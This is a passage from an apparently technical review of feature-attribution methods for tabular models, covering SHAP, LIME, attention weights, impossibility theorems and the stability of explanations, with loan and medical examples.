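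LIME was generally the most stable method, despite having the lowest correlations. Feature ablation was usually stable too, but it had the largest recorded change of any method, 72.6, in one group of wrongly predicted cases.

KernelSHAP's poor results may be only weak evidence against Shapley values themselves. Pereira and colleagues used 200 samples per explanation, while their datasets had 93 features on average and as many as 1,776. When there are more features than samples, KernelSHAP's regression cannot determine all the attributions. TreeSHAP would have given exact values for two of the three models. The logistic regression could also have been used to check the tests, because its coefficients show what it relies on, but the published results combine all three models.

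Pereira and colleagues found only a weak relationship between predictive performance and explanation quality, and had expected a stronger one. A bad model can still be explained faithfully, though, and that explanation is often more useful than one of a good model. As a next step, they propose removing apparently unimportant features and retraining the model, but they would then be explaining one model and testing another.

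### Randomising the model

A sanity check tests whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. The tester replaces the trained parameters with random ones, or retrains the model on shuffled outcomes, and recomputes the explanation. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the original model learned. Raskutti and colleagues cite a study by Adebayo and colleagues in which some methods for highlighting parts of images failed such checks.

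Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned random numbers would pass too. Even a faithful method normally produces somewhat similar attributions before and after randomisation. Suppose the loan model has no interaction and the tester draws both coefficients at random from the same bell curve centred on zero. SHAP would still give the late payment the larger attribution, ignoring signs, about 68% of the time, because our applicant's late payment is further from the average than their card use is, and SHAP correctly accounts for that whatever the coefficients are. The tester should therefore compare the similarity with what a faithful method would produce, not with zero.

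### Faithful to the model or true of the world

With synthetic data, the researcher writes the rule that produces the outcomes, trains a model on the data and checks whether the explanation identifies the features in the rule. This provides a known rule to check against, but the model may have learned a different one. If default depends on column L and the model relies on an identical column C, a faithful explanation identifies C and fails the test.

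Raskutti and colleagues distinguish several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant. The following table applies them to the original loan model, which uses L but not C:

| Question | L | C |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model's output ever change with this feature? | Yes | No |
| Does it help predict default on its own? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it add information to the other columns? | No | No |
| Would a retrained model do worse without it? | No | No |

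Only the top row concerns faithfulness to the model. None of the rows shows whether changing the feature in real life would change the outcome. Raskutti and colleagues prove that an association alone can show this when the feature was assigned at random, as in a clinical trial, but features in hospital records and credit files seldom are.

*Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* (2025) separates "model-true" from "world-true" explanations, but blurs the distinction by calling the recovery of true causes "causal faithfulness". It uses synthetic data on asset prices, credit risk and fraud, typically with two true causes and two or three other features, and measures the share of top-ranked features that are causes. For boosted trees, that share was 100% with gain (the importance measure built into the software), 98% with SHAP, and 47% with gradient methods.

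Some features in the fraud data, such as a later account lock, were consequences of fraud. If the model detects fraud from the lock, a faithful explanation must include the lock, but this test counts that as an error. The gradient result of 47% is also less informative than it looks. A tree's gradient is almost always zero because its output is flat almost everywhere, and random guessing would achieve about the same score with two causes among four or five features.

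A test can also compare quantities that need not agree. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that a feature can have the largest average absolute SHAP value and still have a coefficient of zero in a linear summary of the model. This could happen if a patient's predicted risk rose equally with unusually high and unusually low body temperature. Temperature would strongly affect the predictions, but the two effects would cancel in a linear fit. A tester who treated the linear coefficients as the truth would wrongly reject SHAP's ranking.

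Writing the model by hand as well as the data is safer, because we then know that the loan formula uses L and not C. People may still disagree about how much of the score belongs to L, since that depends on the comparison group and on how the explanation divides the interaction.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better tests would not remove every difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) shows that attributions can be no better than random guessing for answering some questions about a model. The result covers methods that are complete (locally accurate) and linear, including SHAP. Linearity lets TreeSHAP explain each tree separately and add up the results. The theorems also assume a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily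 satisfy.

Suppose two models score applicants on one feature, the percentage of their card limit they use, which is evenly spread between 0% and 100%. In model A, the score rises in a straight line from −1.67 at 0% to 1.67 at 100%. In model B, it rises from −3.33 at 0% to 2 at 60%, then falls to 0 at 100%. Both models have an average score of 0 and give an applicant who uses 80% of their limit a score of 1. Because there is only one feature, completeness alone makes its attribution 1 in both models. But if the applicant reduces their card use to 70%, the score falls to 0.67 in model A and rises to 1.5 in model B, so the applicant cannot tell from the attribution whether the reduction would raise or lower their score.

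A lender could rule out model B by requiring that higher card use never lowers the predicted risk. But then the applicant's question could be answered from the constraint alone, and the SHAP value would add nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and querying the model repeatedly. Here a single extra query, at 70%, is enough. Direct queries are also safer when the provider may be dishonest, because a provider can manipulate post-hoc explanations to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute such as race.

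SHAP satisfies completeness and linearity, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorems when they describe the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. These properties don't guarantee that SHAP values will answer the user's question, though the values may answer a different one. For example, if the model is known to be linear, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the feature's difference from its average gives the coefficient exactly, unless that difference is zero.

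Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is already simple. They prove one version of this for tabular data, and their negative results also hold when the user receives explanations for any finite number of cases. The commentary *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) similarly argues that the methods demonstrably work mainly in simple settings where people hardly need them. That seems too pessimistic for boosted models with shallow trees, which can be too long to read but are much more constrained than the functions in these proofs.

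*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that attributing to whole groups can avoid the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that it orders every pair of features without ties. For example, suppose two models are equally accurate, but one uses column L and the other uses an identical column L′. A faithful ranking puts L first for one model and L′ first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. Allowing a tie avoids the contradiction, and is probably the most sensible way to rank identical columns.

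### Irrelevant features that receive credit

Günther and colleagues find that one kind of explanation, a rule that guarantees the decision for everyone who satisfies it, is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. Some critics of SHAP start from such guarantees. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and a feature is irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

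Suppose the lender rejects anyone whose default probability is above 50%, which in the loan model means only applicants with both problems. For an applicant with high card use but no late payment, the clean payment record guarantees approval on its own, so high card use is irrelevant. But if all four combinations are equally likely, as Huang and Marques-Silva assume, this applicant's Shapley values for rejection are −0.375 for the payment record and +0.125 for card use. With the loan example's real frequencies, card use still gets +0.025.

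Shapley values can even rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva give a function of four yes-or-no features in which two minimal sets guarantee the prediction for a particular case: features 1 and 2, or features 2 and 4. Feature 3 is irrelevant because it is in neither set, yet its Shapley value is 0.083, while feature 4, which is relevant, gets exactly 0. Feature 4 gets 0 because learning it raises the expected output when only feature 1 is known and lowers it by the same amount when only feature 2 is known, and its remaining effects also cancel.

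*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had earlier posed four questions about possible failures, such as whether an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one. A brute-force search then found small functions for which these failures occur. Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three. Their proof does not show how often trained models behave like these functions. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, nevertheless call SHAP a prime example of a provable lack of rigour and recommend methods based on logic.

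The main reply is that Shapley values and sufficient sets are answers to different questions. In the loan example, if the four combinations are equally likely, half of the applicants with high card use are rejected, compared with a quarter of all applicants. Card use moved this applicant closer to rejection, so +0.125 is a reasonable measure of its effect on the expected decision. It is misleading only if the reader takes it to mean that the approval depended on card use.

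The model also uses card use for other applicants, so this case differs from a column the model ignores. Interventional SHAP gives an ignored column zero, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also notes. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) discusses a related Shapley measure of how much features contribute to predictive performance, which gives a feature zero only if it is independent of both the outcome and every other feature. What a non-zero value means therefore depends on the measure. A non-zero interventional SHAP value means that the model uses the feature, provided the calculation is exact. A zero is less conclusive, as feature 4 shows.

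The critics reach a similar diagnosis. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the fault to the value function v(S), not the Shapley formula, and proposes a different function. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), from database research, also suggests that other measures derived from the Shapley value could repair the fault. A simple option sets v(S) to 1 if S guarantees the decision and to 0 otherwise. For the approved applicant, the payment record then gets 1 and card use gets 0, as the critics want. However, these numbers no longer show that high card use brought the applicant closer to rejection.

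## Attention weights and SHAP compared on tabular data

TabNet's masks might rank a patient's age first, while SHAP applied to a random forest ranks blood pressure first. Both explanations could be right, because the two models may rely on different features. The disagreement would be more troubling if both explanations described the same model, because an analyst would have to decide which one to believe. Several studies have compared attention weights with other explanations on tabular data, but only some compared explanations of the same model.

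### Early evidence from the developers

The papers that introduced TabNet and the FT-Transformer both presented evidence that attention weights identify relevant features. Arık and Pfister plotted TabNet's masks on synthetic data with known relevant features, and the masks gave little weight to the irrelevant ones. They also reported that TabNet's feature ranking on the Adult census data, a standard income dataset, was consistent with known rankings.

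The synthetic test was fairly easy. As *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* points out, the input features in these datasets were independent of each other, and the relevant ones were directly related to the outcome. The model therefore had no correlated substitutes for the relevant features. Any method that follows predictive signal should do well under those conditions.

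Gorishniy and colleagues used a better test for the FT-Transformer. They ranked features by permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time and measures how much the model's performance falls. They then compared this ranking with two that take less compute, one from average attention weights and the other from integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference row to the actual row. The two matched the permutation ranking about equally well.

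All three rankings described the same trained model, and permutation importance changes that model's inputs, so the test gives evidence about what the model relied on. But the test did not include SHAP, and it compared rankings for whole datasets, which can be correct even when the explanations for individuals are wrong. Suppose one loan applicant has attention scores of 0.7 for late payment and 0.3 for card use, and another has 0.3 and 0.7. Swapping the two applicants' explanations would leave the average scores unchanged.

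### Both explanations from one model

The most direct comparison with SHAP comes from a study of liver cancer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable deep learning model*, trained a TabNet to predict which patients would have significant immune-related side effects within three months of starting immunotherapy. The model used 51 measurements taken before treatment. It learned from 453 patients at one hospital, 141 of whom had such side effects, and reached an AUC of 0.78 on 201 patients from two other hospitals. Pan and colleagues then ranked the features by their average mask weights and by SHAP:

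| Feature | Rank by mask | Rank by SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| CD4/CD8 ratio (balance of two types of T cell) | 1 | 1 |
| IgG (a type of antibody) | 2 | 2 |
| Albumin | 3 | 3 |
| Platelet count | 4 | 5 |
| Share of CD19-positive B cells | 5 | 6 |
| Neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio | 6 | not reported |
| Age | 7 | 4 |
| Cancer stage | 8 | 7 |

Two unrelated rankings of 51 features would have the same top three in the same order about once in 125,000 times, so chance does not plausibly explain the match. The main difference is age, which SHAP ranks three places higher. The neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio appears in the results, but Pan and colleagues do not list it among the 51 predictors, although they list the two cell counts used to calculate it. At least one of the two lists probably contains a mistake.

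SHAP also showed the direction of each effect, which mask weights cannot. Higher IgG generally raised the predicted risk, while higher albumin lowered it.

Pan and colleagues also trained a smaller TabNet on the ten features that SHAP ranked highest. Its AUC on the outside patients was 0.75, close to the full model's 0.78, which suggests that these features are informative. But the smaller model's performance is weak evidence of which features the full model used, and they did not test the ten features with the largest mask weights, or ten random ones. They also compared the rankings for the final model only. They had refitted the TabNet on 500 resampled versions of the training data to check its performance, and recomputing both rankings each time would have shown whether the agreement was reliable.

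*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) compares attention weights with SHAP on TabPFN, using synthetic data. The basic dataset had 1,500 training rows, two informative features and six random ones. TabPFN reached an AUC of 0.974. Most of the attention in its last layer went to the two informative features, which also had by far the largest SHAP attributions. Both methods ranked the same feature first.

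What attention showed about the features depended on the layer. In layer 3, attention concentrated on the token for the label, the outcome that TabPFN is predicting, so an analyst who looked only at that layer would have learned little about the features. In the middle layers, it spread across the features before settling on the informative ones. The last layer gave the best picture, which was easy to see here because the correct answer was known, but a lender would have to choose a layer without knowing the answer.

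Hu and Ghelichi then added random columns to bring the total to 512 features, and the two informative features still received the most attention. The result was the same when they increased the training set to 12,000 rows and, separately, when they flipped up to 35% of the labels. Random columns are a weak test, though, because a model that predicts well has to ignore them.

Correlated columns caused more trouble. When Hu and Ghelichi added nonlinear transformations of the informative features, the AUC stayed high, but the attention spread to the new columns. In a test with eight such columns among 512, one of the original features dropped out of the top two in both the attention and SHAP rankings. This is better evidence that the two methods track the same thing, because both shifted away from the features that had generated the outcome. A likely explanation is that TabPFN used the new columns,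 in which case both rankings were faithful to the model. Hu and Ghelichi did not test this by changing the columns one at a time, and they give no measure of how closely the complete rankings agreed.

Extracting attention weights can also take extra time and memory. TabPFN normally uses a fast form of attention that does not provide the full weight matrices. To get these matrices, Hu and Ghelichi had to switch to a slower form, and its memory requirements kept them from testing tables that were both long and wide.

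For very wide tables, attention may still be the more practical choice. In *TabPFN-Wide*, Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025) continued TabPFN's pretraining on synthetic tables with thousands of columns so it could handle genetic data. One of their cancer datasets has 60,664 features for 247 patients. They consider SHAP too computationally demanding for such data because it must evaluate each feature many times, and they argue that having so few patients makes SHAP's results less stable.

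Kolberg and colleagues scored each feature by the attention it received from the label's token, averaged over all rows, heads and layers. They turned off TabPFN's grouping of columns so that each feature had its own weight. They then generated datasets with k predictive features and counted how many of these were among the k features with the highest scores. Attention did about as well as the built-in importance measure of a random forest. This result shows that attention can find predictive features in wide data, but the test did not include SHAP, so it does not show which method does this better.

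Kolberg and colleagues also applied the method to real cancers and searched the medical literature for the ten genes with the highest scores:

| Cancer | Direct link to this cancer | Link to cancer in general | No known link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ovarian | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Sarcoma | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Low-grade glioma (brain) | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The breast cancer result is impressive, and it includes well-known genes such as ESR1 and GATA3. The links to cancer in general are harder to interpret, because researchers have connected many genes with cancer in some way. A search for ten randomly chosen genes would have shown how many links to expect by chance. Even a strong result would mainly establish plausibility, since a gene can matter in breast cancer without influencing this model's predictions. Kolberg and colleagues themselves advise caution about applying the method to realistic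 biomedical data.

### sTabNet's attention against SHAP on boosted trees

The strongest claim for attention over SHAP comes from a comparison between two different models. *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models* (Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues, 2024) introduces sTabNet, a sparsely connected network that begins with an attention layer over the input features. The researchers tested it on synthetic datasets with 1,000 rows and 100 features, 10 informative and 90 noise. The task was to sort the rows into six classes. They varied how far apart the classes were and repeated each test on 100 random splits.

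As the classes moved closer together, SHAP values separated informative features from noise less clearly, while sTabNet's attention weights still separated them fairly clearly. Raieli and colleagues conclude that attention is the better measure of importance. However, they computed the SHAP values for XGBoost, whose accuracy fell more steeply than sTabNet's as the task became harder. If XGBoost had started to rely on noise, a faithful explanation would have to assign some importance to the noise. The researchers come close to saying this when they describe the SHAP values as an expression of XGBoost's predictive ability. To show that attention is better than SHAP, they would have needed to apply SHAP to sTabNet.

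They also removed features in order of attention weight and retrained the network each time. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the top features first. This confirms that the columns with high attention weights were informative, but like other retraining tests, it does not show how the original network used them.

Raieli and colleagues ranked the 14 features of the Adult census data with six methods, and their results give a rough idea of how much disagreement to expect. Spearman's correlation between the attention and SHAP rankings is 0.58, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Both methods rank capital gain first and age third, but attention ranks capital loss fourth and SHAP ranks it eleventh.

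A value of 0.58 is less poor than it may look, because SHAP's correlation with XGBoost's own importance measure is only 0.76. Attention's correlation with that measure is 0.78, so if the SHAP values again describe XGBoost, attention from a different model matches XGBoost's importance measure about as well as SHAP does. Attention weights from different versions of sTabNet also agree only partly. On a breast cancer dataset, the researchers built three versions with different rules for connecting the features. Their accuracy was comparable, but the correlations between their attention weights were only 0.67 to 0.70.

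### Four health datasets

Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, carried out the most detailed comparison. They trained five models on four public health datasets, which concern Caesarean births, diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease), breast cancer and early diabetes. They used the software's default settings to keep the comparison simple. The models' accuracy on the test data was:

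| Model | Caesarean births | Retinopathy | Breast cancer | Early diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.5% | 67.9% | 97.1% | 99.4% |
| XGBoost | 98.2% | 69.7% | 97.1% | 98.1% |
| Gradient boosting | 93.2% | 71.4% | 95.9% | 98.7% |
| EBM | 95.5% | 69.1% | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| TabNet | 95.1% | 54.3% | 43.3% | 39.7% |

The random forest had the best average rank, so Qureshi and colleagues used SHAP and LIME to explain the forest. For TabNet and the EBM, they used the models' own explanations. They then measured how well the rankings from SHAP, LIME and TabNet agreed for individual patients:

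| Pair | Caesarean births | Retinopathy | Breast cancer | Early diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| LIME and TabNet | −0.08 | −0.50 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| SHAP and TabNet | −0.06 | −0.47 | −0.50 | −0.57 |

The negative scores may not mean that TabNet's masks contradict SHAP, because TabNet failed to learn two of the tasks. Each dataset has only two classes, so reversing all of TabNet's predictions would have raised its accuracy to 57% for breast cancer and 60% for early diabetes. There is no reason for the masks of such a model to match the SHAP values of a forest with 97% or 99% accuracy. The least negative score is for Caesarean births, the only dataset on which TabNet performed well. Qureshi and colleagues describe these scores as differences between whole configurations of model and explanation.

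LIME and SHAP sometimes agreed poorly even when they explained the same forest, with an agreement score of only 0.08 on the retinopathy data. Several columns in that dataset are versions of the same measurement, such as counts of small lesions at different detection thresholds, so two methods can easily select different versions.

### Why unrelated rankings can score below zero

The way the agreement score is calculated makes the negative numbers look worse than they are. The score is the average of four Spearman correlations, calculated on the top two, three, four and five features from each explanation. A feature may be in one list and not in the other, and Qureshi and colleagues do not specify what rank it then gets. A natural choice is to tie all the missing features for last place.

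Consider two rankings of 20 loan features under this rule. The first begins with late payment, card use, income and age, and the second begins with income, age, late payment and card use. From fifth place on they are identical. Spearman's correlation for the complete rankings is 0.99, but the score is much lower:

| Features compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Top 2 | −0.89 |
| Top 3 | −0.60 |
| Top 4 | −0.60 |
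| Top 5 | 0.20 |
| Average (the agreement score) | −0.47 |

The top-two lists share no features, so every feature ranked high in one is last in the other, which produces a strong negative correlation. The average of −0.47 equals the score for SHAP and TabNet on the retinopathy data, even though their rankings are almost the same.

If the top-five lists have no features in common, the score is −0.87. Two random rankings would score about −0.65 on average with 16 features, as in the early diabetes data, and about −0.75 with 30, as in the breast cancer data. The reported scores comparing SHAP with TabNet are −0.57 on the diabetes data and −0.50 on the breast cancer data. By this calculation, the two explanations agreed slightly more than random rankings would on these datasets, and considerably more on the Caesarean data.

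If the calculation instead dropped every feature that appeared in only one list, random rankings would average zero, and the negative scores would mean that the explanations tended to reverse each other's order. Without knowing which rule the researchers used, a reader cannot tell whether −0.5 indicates conflict or weak agreement. The researchers could have settled this in minutes by shuffling the features at random and recalculating the score.

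Qureshi and colleagues also looked at which features were important overall. For Caesarean births, SHAP emphasised a previous Caesarean, domestic violence, the number of antenatal visits and the type of residence. TabNet emphasised recent births, reading newspapers or magazines, a previous Caesarean and the household's toilet facilities. Only a previous Caesarean appears in both lists. For breast cancer, both methods highlighted the size, shape and texture of the tumour cells, which agrees with medical knowledge. But TabNet was wrong about most of these patients, so a plausible list of features doesn't prove that a model works. Almost every column in that dataset describes size, shape or texture, so nearly any selection would have looked reasonable.

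### Fidelity, length and sensitivity

The same study also compared the explanations' fidelity, length and sensitivity. Score fidelity is 1 minus the average difference between the model's probability and the one reconstructed from the explanation. Decision fidelity is the share of patients for whom the two probabilities lead to the same predicted class. Length is the number of terms more than 10% as large as the explanation's largest term. Sensitivity is the total change in the explanation after the researchers added a little random noise to the patient's data, so lower numbers mean more stable explanations.

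| Measure and method | Caesarean births | Retinopathy | Breast cancer | Early diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score fidelity, LIME | 0.890 | 0.832 | 0.883 | 0.791 |
| Score fidelity, SHAP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Decision fidelity, LIME | 0.932 | 0.538 | 0.983 | 0.917 |
| Decision fidelity, SHAP | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Length, LIME | 1.82 | 9.86 | 9.93 | 9.95 |
| Length, SHAP | 3.86 | 11.44 | 13.86 | 8.93 |
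| Length, EBM | 7.68 | 20.11 | 28.40 | 20.53 |
| Length, TabNet | 4.31 | 6.10 | 6.21 | 11.53 |
| Sensitivity, LIME | 0.0477 | 0.0428 | 0.0422 | 0.0672 |
| Sensitivity, SHAP | 0.0002 | 0.0132 | 0.0078 | 0.0002 |
| Sensitivity, EBM | 0.0000 | 0.0021 | 0.0175 | 0.0000 |
| Sensitivity, TabNet | 0.0006 | 0.0009 | 0.0000 | 0.0201 |

SHAP's perfect score fidelity follows from local accuracy, so, as Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that SHAP outperformed LIME in a fair comparison. SHAP's decision fidelity of 0.994 means that its explanations disagreed with the model's decision for about two patients, which they attribute to rounding. LIME's result is more worrying, because on the retinopathy data its local approximation predicted the same class as the forest for only 54% of patients.

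The explanation lengths are hard to compare because LIME's were capped at ten features and the EBM's included pairwise terms. With a lower cutoff of 1%, the average EBM explanation for breast cancer had 56 terms, although the dataset has only 30 columns. SHAP's had 25 and TabNet's had 7. TabNet's short explanations would be an advantage if the model had been accurate, but for breast cancer they list the few features that a failed model attended to.

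The sensitivity scores have a similar problem, because they add up changes in quantities with different units. An EBM's terms are in log-odds, for example, while mask weights are not. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for every column, which is negligible for age in years but could be large for a measurement that varies between 0 and 0.1. Some of the low scores also follow from how the models work. An EBM's explanation changes only if the noise moves a feature's value into another bin. The comparison between LIME and SHAP is more reliable because both explained the same forest, and LIME was clearly less stable.

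Qureshi and colleagues also tested Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule under which the model almost always gives the same answer. When they raised the required precision from 90% to 99%, the rules for early diabetes grew from 2.1 to 3.6 conditions on average, and the share of patients a rule applied to fell from 36% to 19%. For retinopathy, the rules grew from 11 to 17 conditions and the share fell from 2% to 1%. Small amounts of noise often changed which features a rule used, especially for breast cancer. Noise changed one early diabetes patient's rule from an age of at most 47.5 to an age above 58. These conditions cannot both describe the same person unless the software made an error.

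### Finding connections between features

Attention weights also seem to show which features the model combines, because each feature's token has a weight for every other feature's token. *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning* tested this on synthetic data with known connections between columns. Two columns are connected if they remain related when all the other columns are known. In a chain where income affects card use and card use affects late payments, income and late payments are correlated but not connected, because income doesn't help predict late payments once card use is known.

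The study used six datasets, each with nine features and an outcome. Three had linear relationships and normally distributed values, and three had nonlinear relationships. To predict the outcome, the researchers trained the FT-Transformer and three graph neural networks, which pass information between features along weighted connections. For the FT-Transformer, they averaged the attention weights over rows, heads and layers, removed each feature's weight on itself, and rescaled the rest.

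They then calculated an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen true connection has a larger weight than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance. As a reference they used BDgraph, a statistical method designed to find such connections. The ranges below cover training sets of 1,000 to 4,000 rows:

| Dataset | FT-Transformer | FiGNN | INCE | T2G-Former | BDgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
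| Linear 1 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.41 | 0.51–0.53 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Linear 2 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Linear 3 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.95–0.99 |
| Nonlinear 1 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.58–0.67 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.59–0.61 |
| Nonlinear 2 | 0.37–0.39 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.44–0.55 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Nonlinear 3 | 0.44–0.48 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.47–0.53 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.65–0.67 |

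On average, the neural networks were close to chance, and training on up to 100,000 rows did not help. BDgraph was nearly perfect on the linear data and usually better than the networks on the nonlinear data, except on the first nonlinear dataset, where the FT-Transformer did better. That result may be partly luck, because ten columns form only 45 pairs, so weights unrelated to the true connections could easily score 0.4 or 0.6 on one dataset. On the next dataset, the FT-Transformer scored only 0.37 to 0.39, which is worse than chance.

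This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use attention maps to discover how medical measurements relate to each other, but it is weaker evidence about whether the maps describe the model. The networks learned only to predict one column, which they could do without finding every connection among the other nine. BDgraph's results on the first nonlinear dataset show the difference between finding connections and predicting the outcome. It explained only 29% of the variation in the outcome, while the FT-Transformer explained about 70%. The test also used the weights between all pairs of tokens, whereas the feature scores that Gorishniy and colleagues proposed use only the summary token's weights.

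However, most of the networks predicted better when the researchers let information pass only along the true connections, so the unrestricted networks had evidently not learned some useful structure. The improvement was larger with little training data. With 1,000 rows of the first nonlinear dataset, the share of variation explained rose from 62% to 69% for INCE and from 69% to 70% for the FT-Transformer.

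### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies tests whether attention weights or SHAP values better predict the effect of changing a model's inputs. The test by Gorishniy and colleagues comes closest, but it uses integrated gradients instead of SHAP and checks only global rankings.

A better experiment would use one trained model, such as an FT-Transformer that predicts loan default, and calculate both explanations for the same applicants. It would measure attention in more than one way, including attention weights multiplied by value vectors. To compare feature rankings, it would use absolute SHAP values, because attention weights are never negative. It would also report the background data used to calculate the SHAP values.

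The researchers would then replace each applicant's top-ranked features and record how much the model's score changes. This would catch failures like the one in the earlier TabNet example, where card use controls the mask on late payments but has a relevance score of zero. For an applicant with high card use and late payments, switching to low card use lowers that model's score by 1, so a ranking that leaves out card use would do badly on this test.

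How the test replaces values could determine whether attention or SHAP scores better, because copying values from background rows favours interventional SHAP. The experiment should therefore also draw replacements from applicants with similar values in the other columns, and replace closely related columns together. If attention scores better under one method and SHAP under another, the researchers should report both results.

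The whole procedure needs repeating with perhaps ten models that differ only in their random starting values. If SHAP beats attention by less than the results vary between models, the difference means little. Random rankings would provide the lowest baseline. With 20 features, for instance, two random top-five lists share 1.25 features on average, so sharing one or two is no evidence of agreement. A single global ranking, applied to every applicant, would be a tougher baseline. If it predicts the score changes as well as an applicant's own attention weights do, the weights contain no useful information specific to that applicant.

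## Stability across reruns, retraining and methods

A lender that explains the same rejection twice may get two different lists of reasons. The software may have drawn a new random sample, or the lender may have retrained the model in between. The applicant's data may have changed slightly, or a second analyst may have preferred another method. The first three causes affect the main kinds of explanation differently:

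| Explanation | Changes on a rerun? | Changes after retraining? | Changes after a small input change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP with random samples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TreeSHAP with fixed background data | No | Yes | If a value crosses a split |
| Attention weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Terms of a scorecard, tree or EBM | No | Yes | If a value crosses a cut-off |

An explanation can change sharply after a small input change and still be faithful to the model. Suppose the loan model treats card use as high once it reaches 50% of the limit. If an applicant with a late payment goes from 49% to 51%, the score jumps from −1 to 1.5, and the SHAP value for card use jumps from −1.025 to 1.025. A smoother explanation would be less faithful, because the model itself is abrupt. A change in the explanation is more worrying when the prediction stays the same.

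### Rerunning SHAP on the same model

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations vary when the applicant's data stay the same. They used one random seed to train the model and another to draw the background rows. Fixing one seed and varying the other gave five explanations per person, and therefore ten pairs to compare. They tested a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a plain neural network and an FT-Transformer, usually with 100 background rows.

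They compared explanations by the Euclidean distance between their attributions, by whether their top three features were the same, and by how much their full rankings overlapped, with more weight on the top. The last two measures use only the rankings. To judge whether a difference was large, they simulated random explanations. For the distance measure, they divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random. For the ranking measures, they generated random variations on a shared order, with large departures less likely than small ones.

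The FT-Transformer results with random background rows were:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs whose top three exceeded the baseline | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

Two top-three lists exceed the baseline if they differ by even one feature, because replacing one of the three gives a distance of 0.5, which is above the threshold. The disagreement in the last column is more serious. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the five runs did not all agree on the most important feature for 68% of borrowers.

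By straight-line distance, the same explanations looked almost perfectly stable, and the share above the baseline rounded to 0%. But the ranking of features can change even when this distance is small. If one run gives four features 0.050, 0.048, 0.046 and 0.044, and another gives them 0.045, 0.047, 0.049 and 0.051, the distance is only 0.009, yet the ranking is reversed. The baseline was also easy to stay below. Under Hwang and colleagues' formula, its threshold for the Give Me Some Credit data is about 0.125, while explanations with random backgrounds were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those that used all the training rows. Only 6.7% of these borrowers had serious payment problems, so most attributions are probably much smaller than the simulated ones.

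On the two small datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did, but on the two large ones it changed them less. This is plausible, since a model trained on 36,000 rows should vary less between training runs, while 100 background rows are a small sample whatever the dataset's size.

Hwang and colleagues used KernelSHAP even for the tree models, so that every model was explained the same way. With ten features or fewer, their settings covered every coalition, so the remaining noise should come from the background rows. TreeSHAP would have much the same noise if an analyst drew 100 new background rows each time. With fixed rows it would have none, but the result would still depend on which rows the analyst drew. The FT-Transformer's attention weights would also have been identical on every rerun, but so would SHAP values if the background rows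 and coalitions were fixed.

Using more background data makes SHAP explanations more stable. On the Give Me Some Credit data, raising the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced top-three disagreement from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows practically eliminated it. On German Credit, however, 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks still disagreed even with all 790 rows as background data, because KernelSHAP was sampling 1,024 of the 65,536 possible coalitions. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) addresses this sampling noise with ST-SHAP, a variant that chooses coalitions more systematically. On the Adult census data, ST-SHAP generally selected features more consistently than ordinary KernelSHAP.

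### Stable backgrounds and confident predictions

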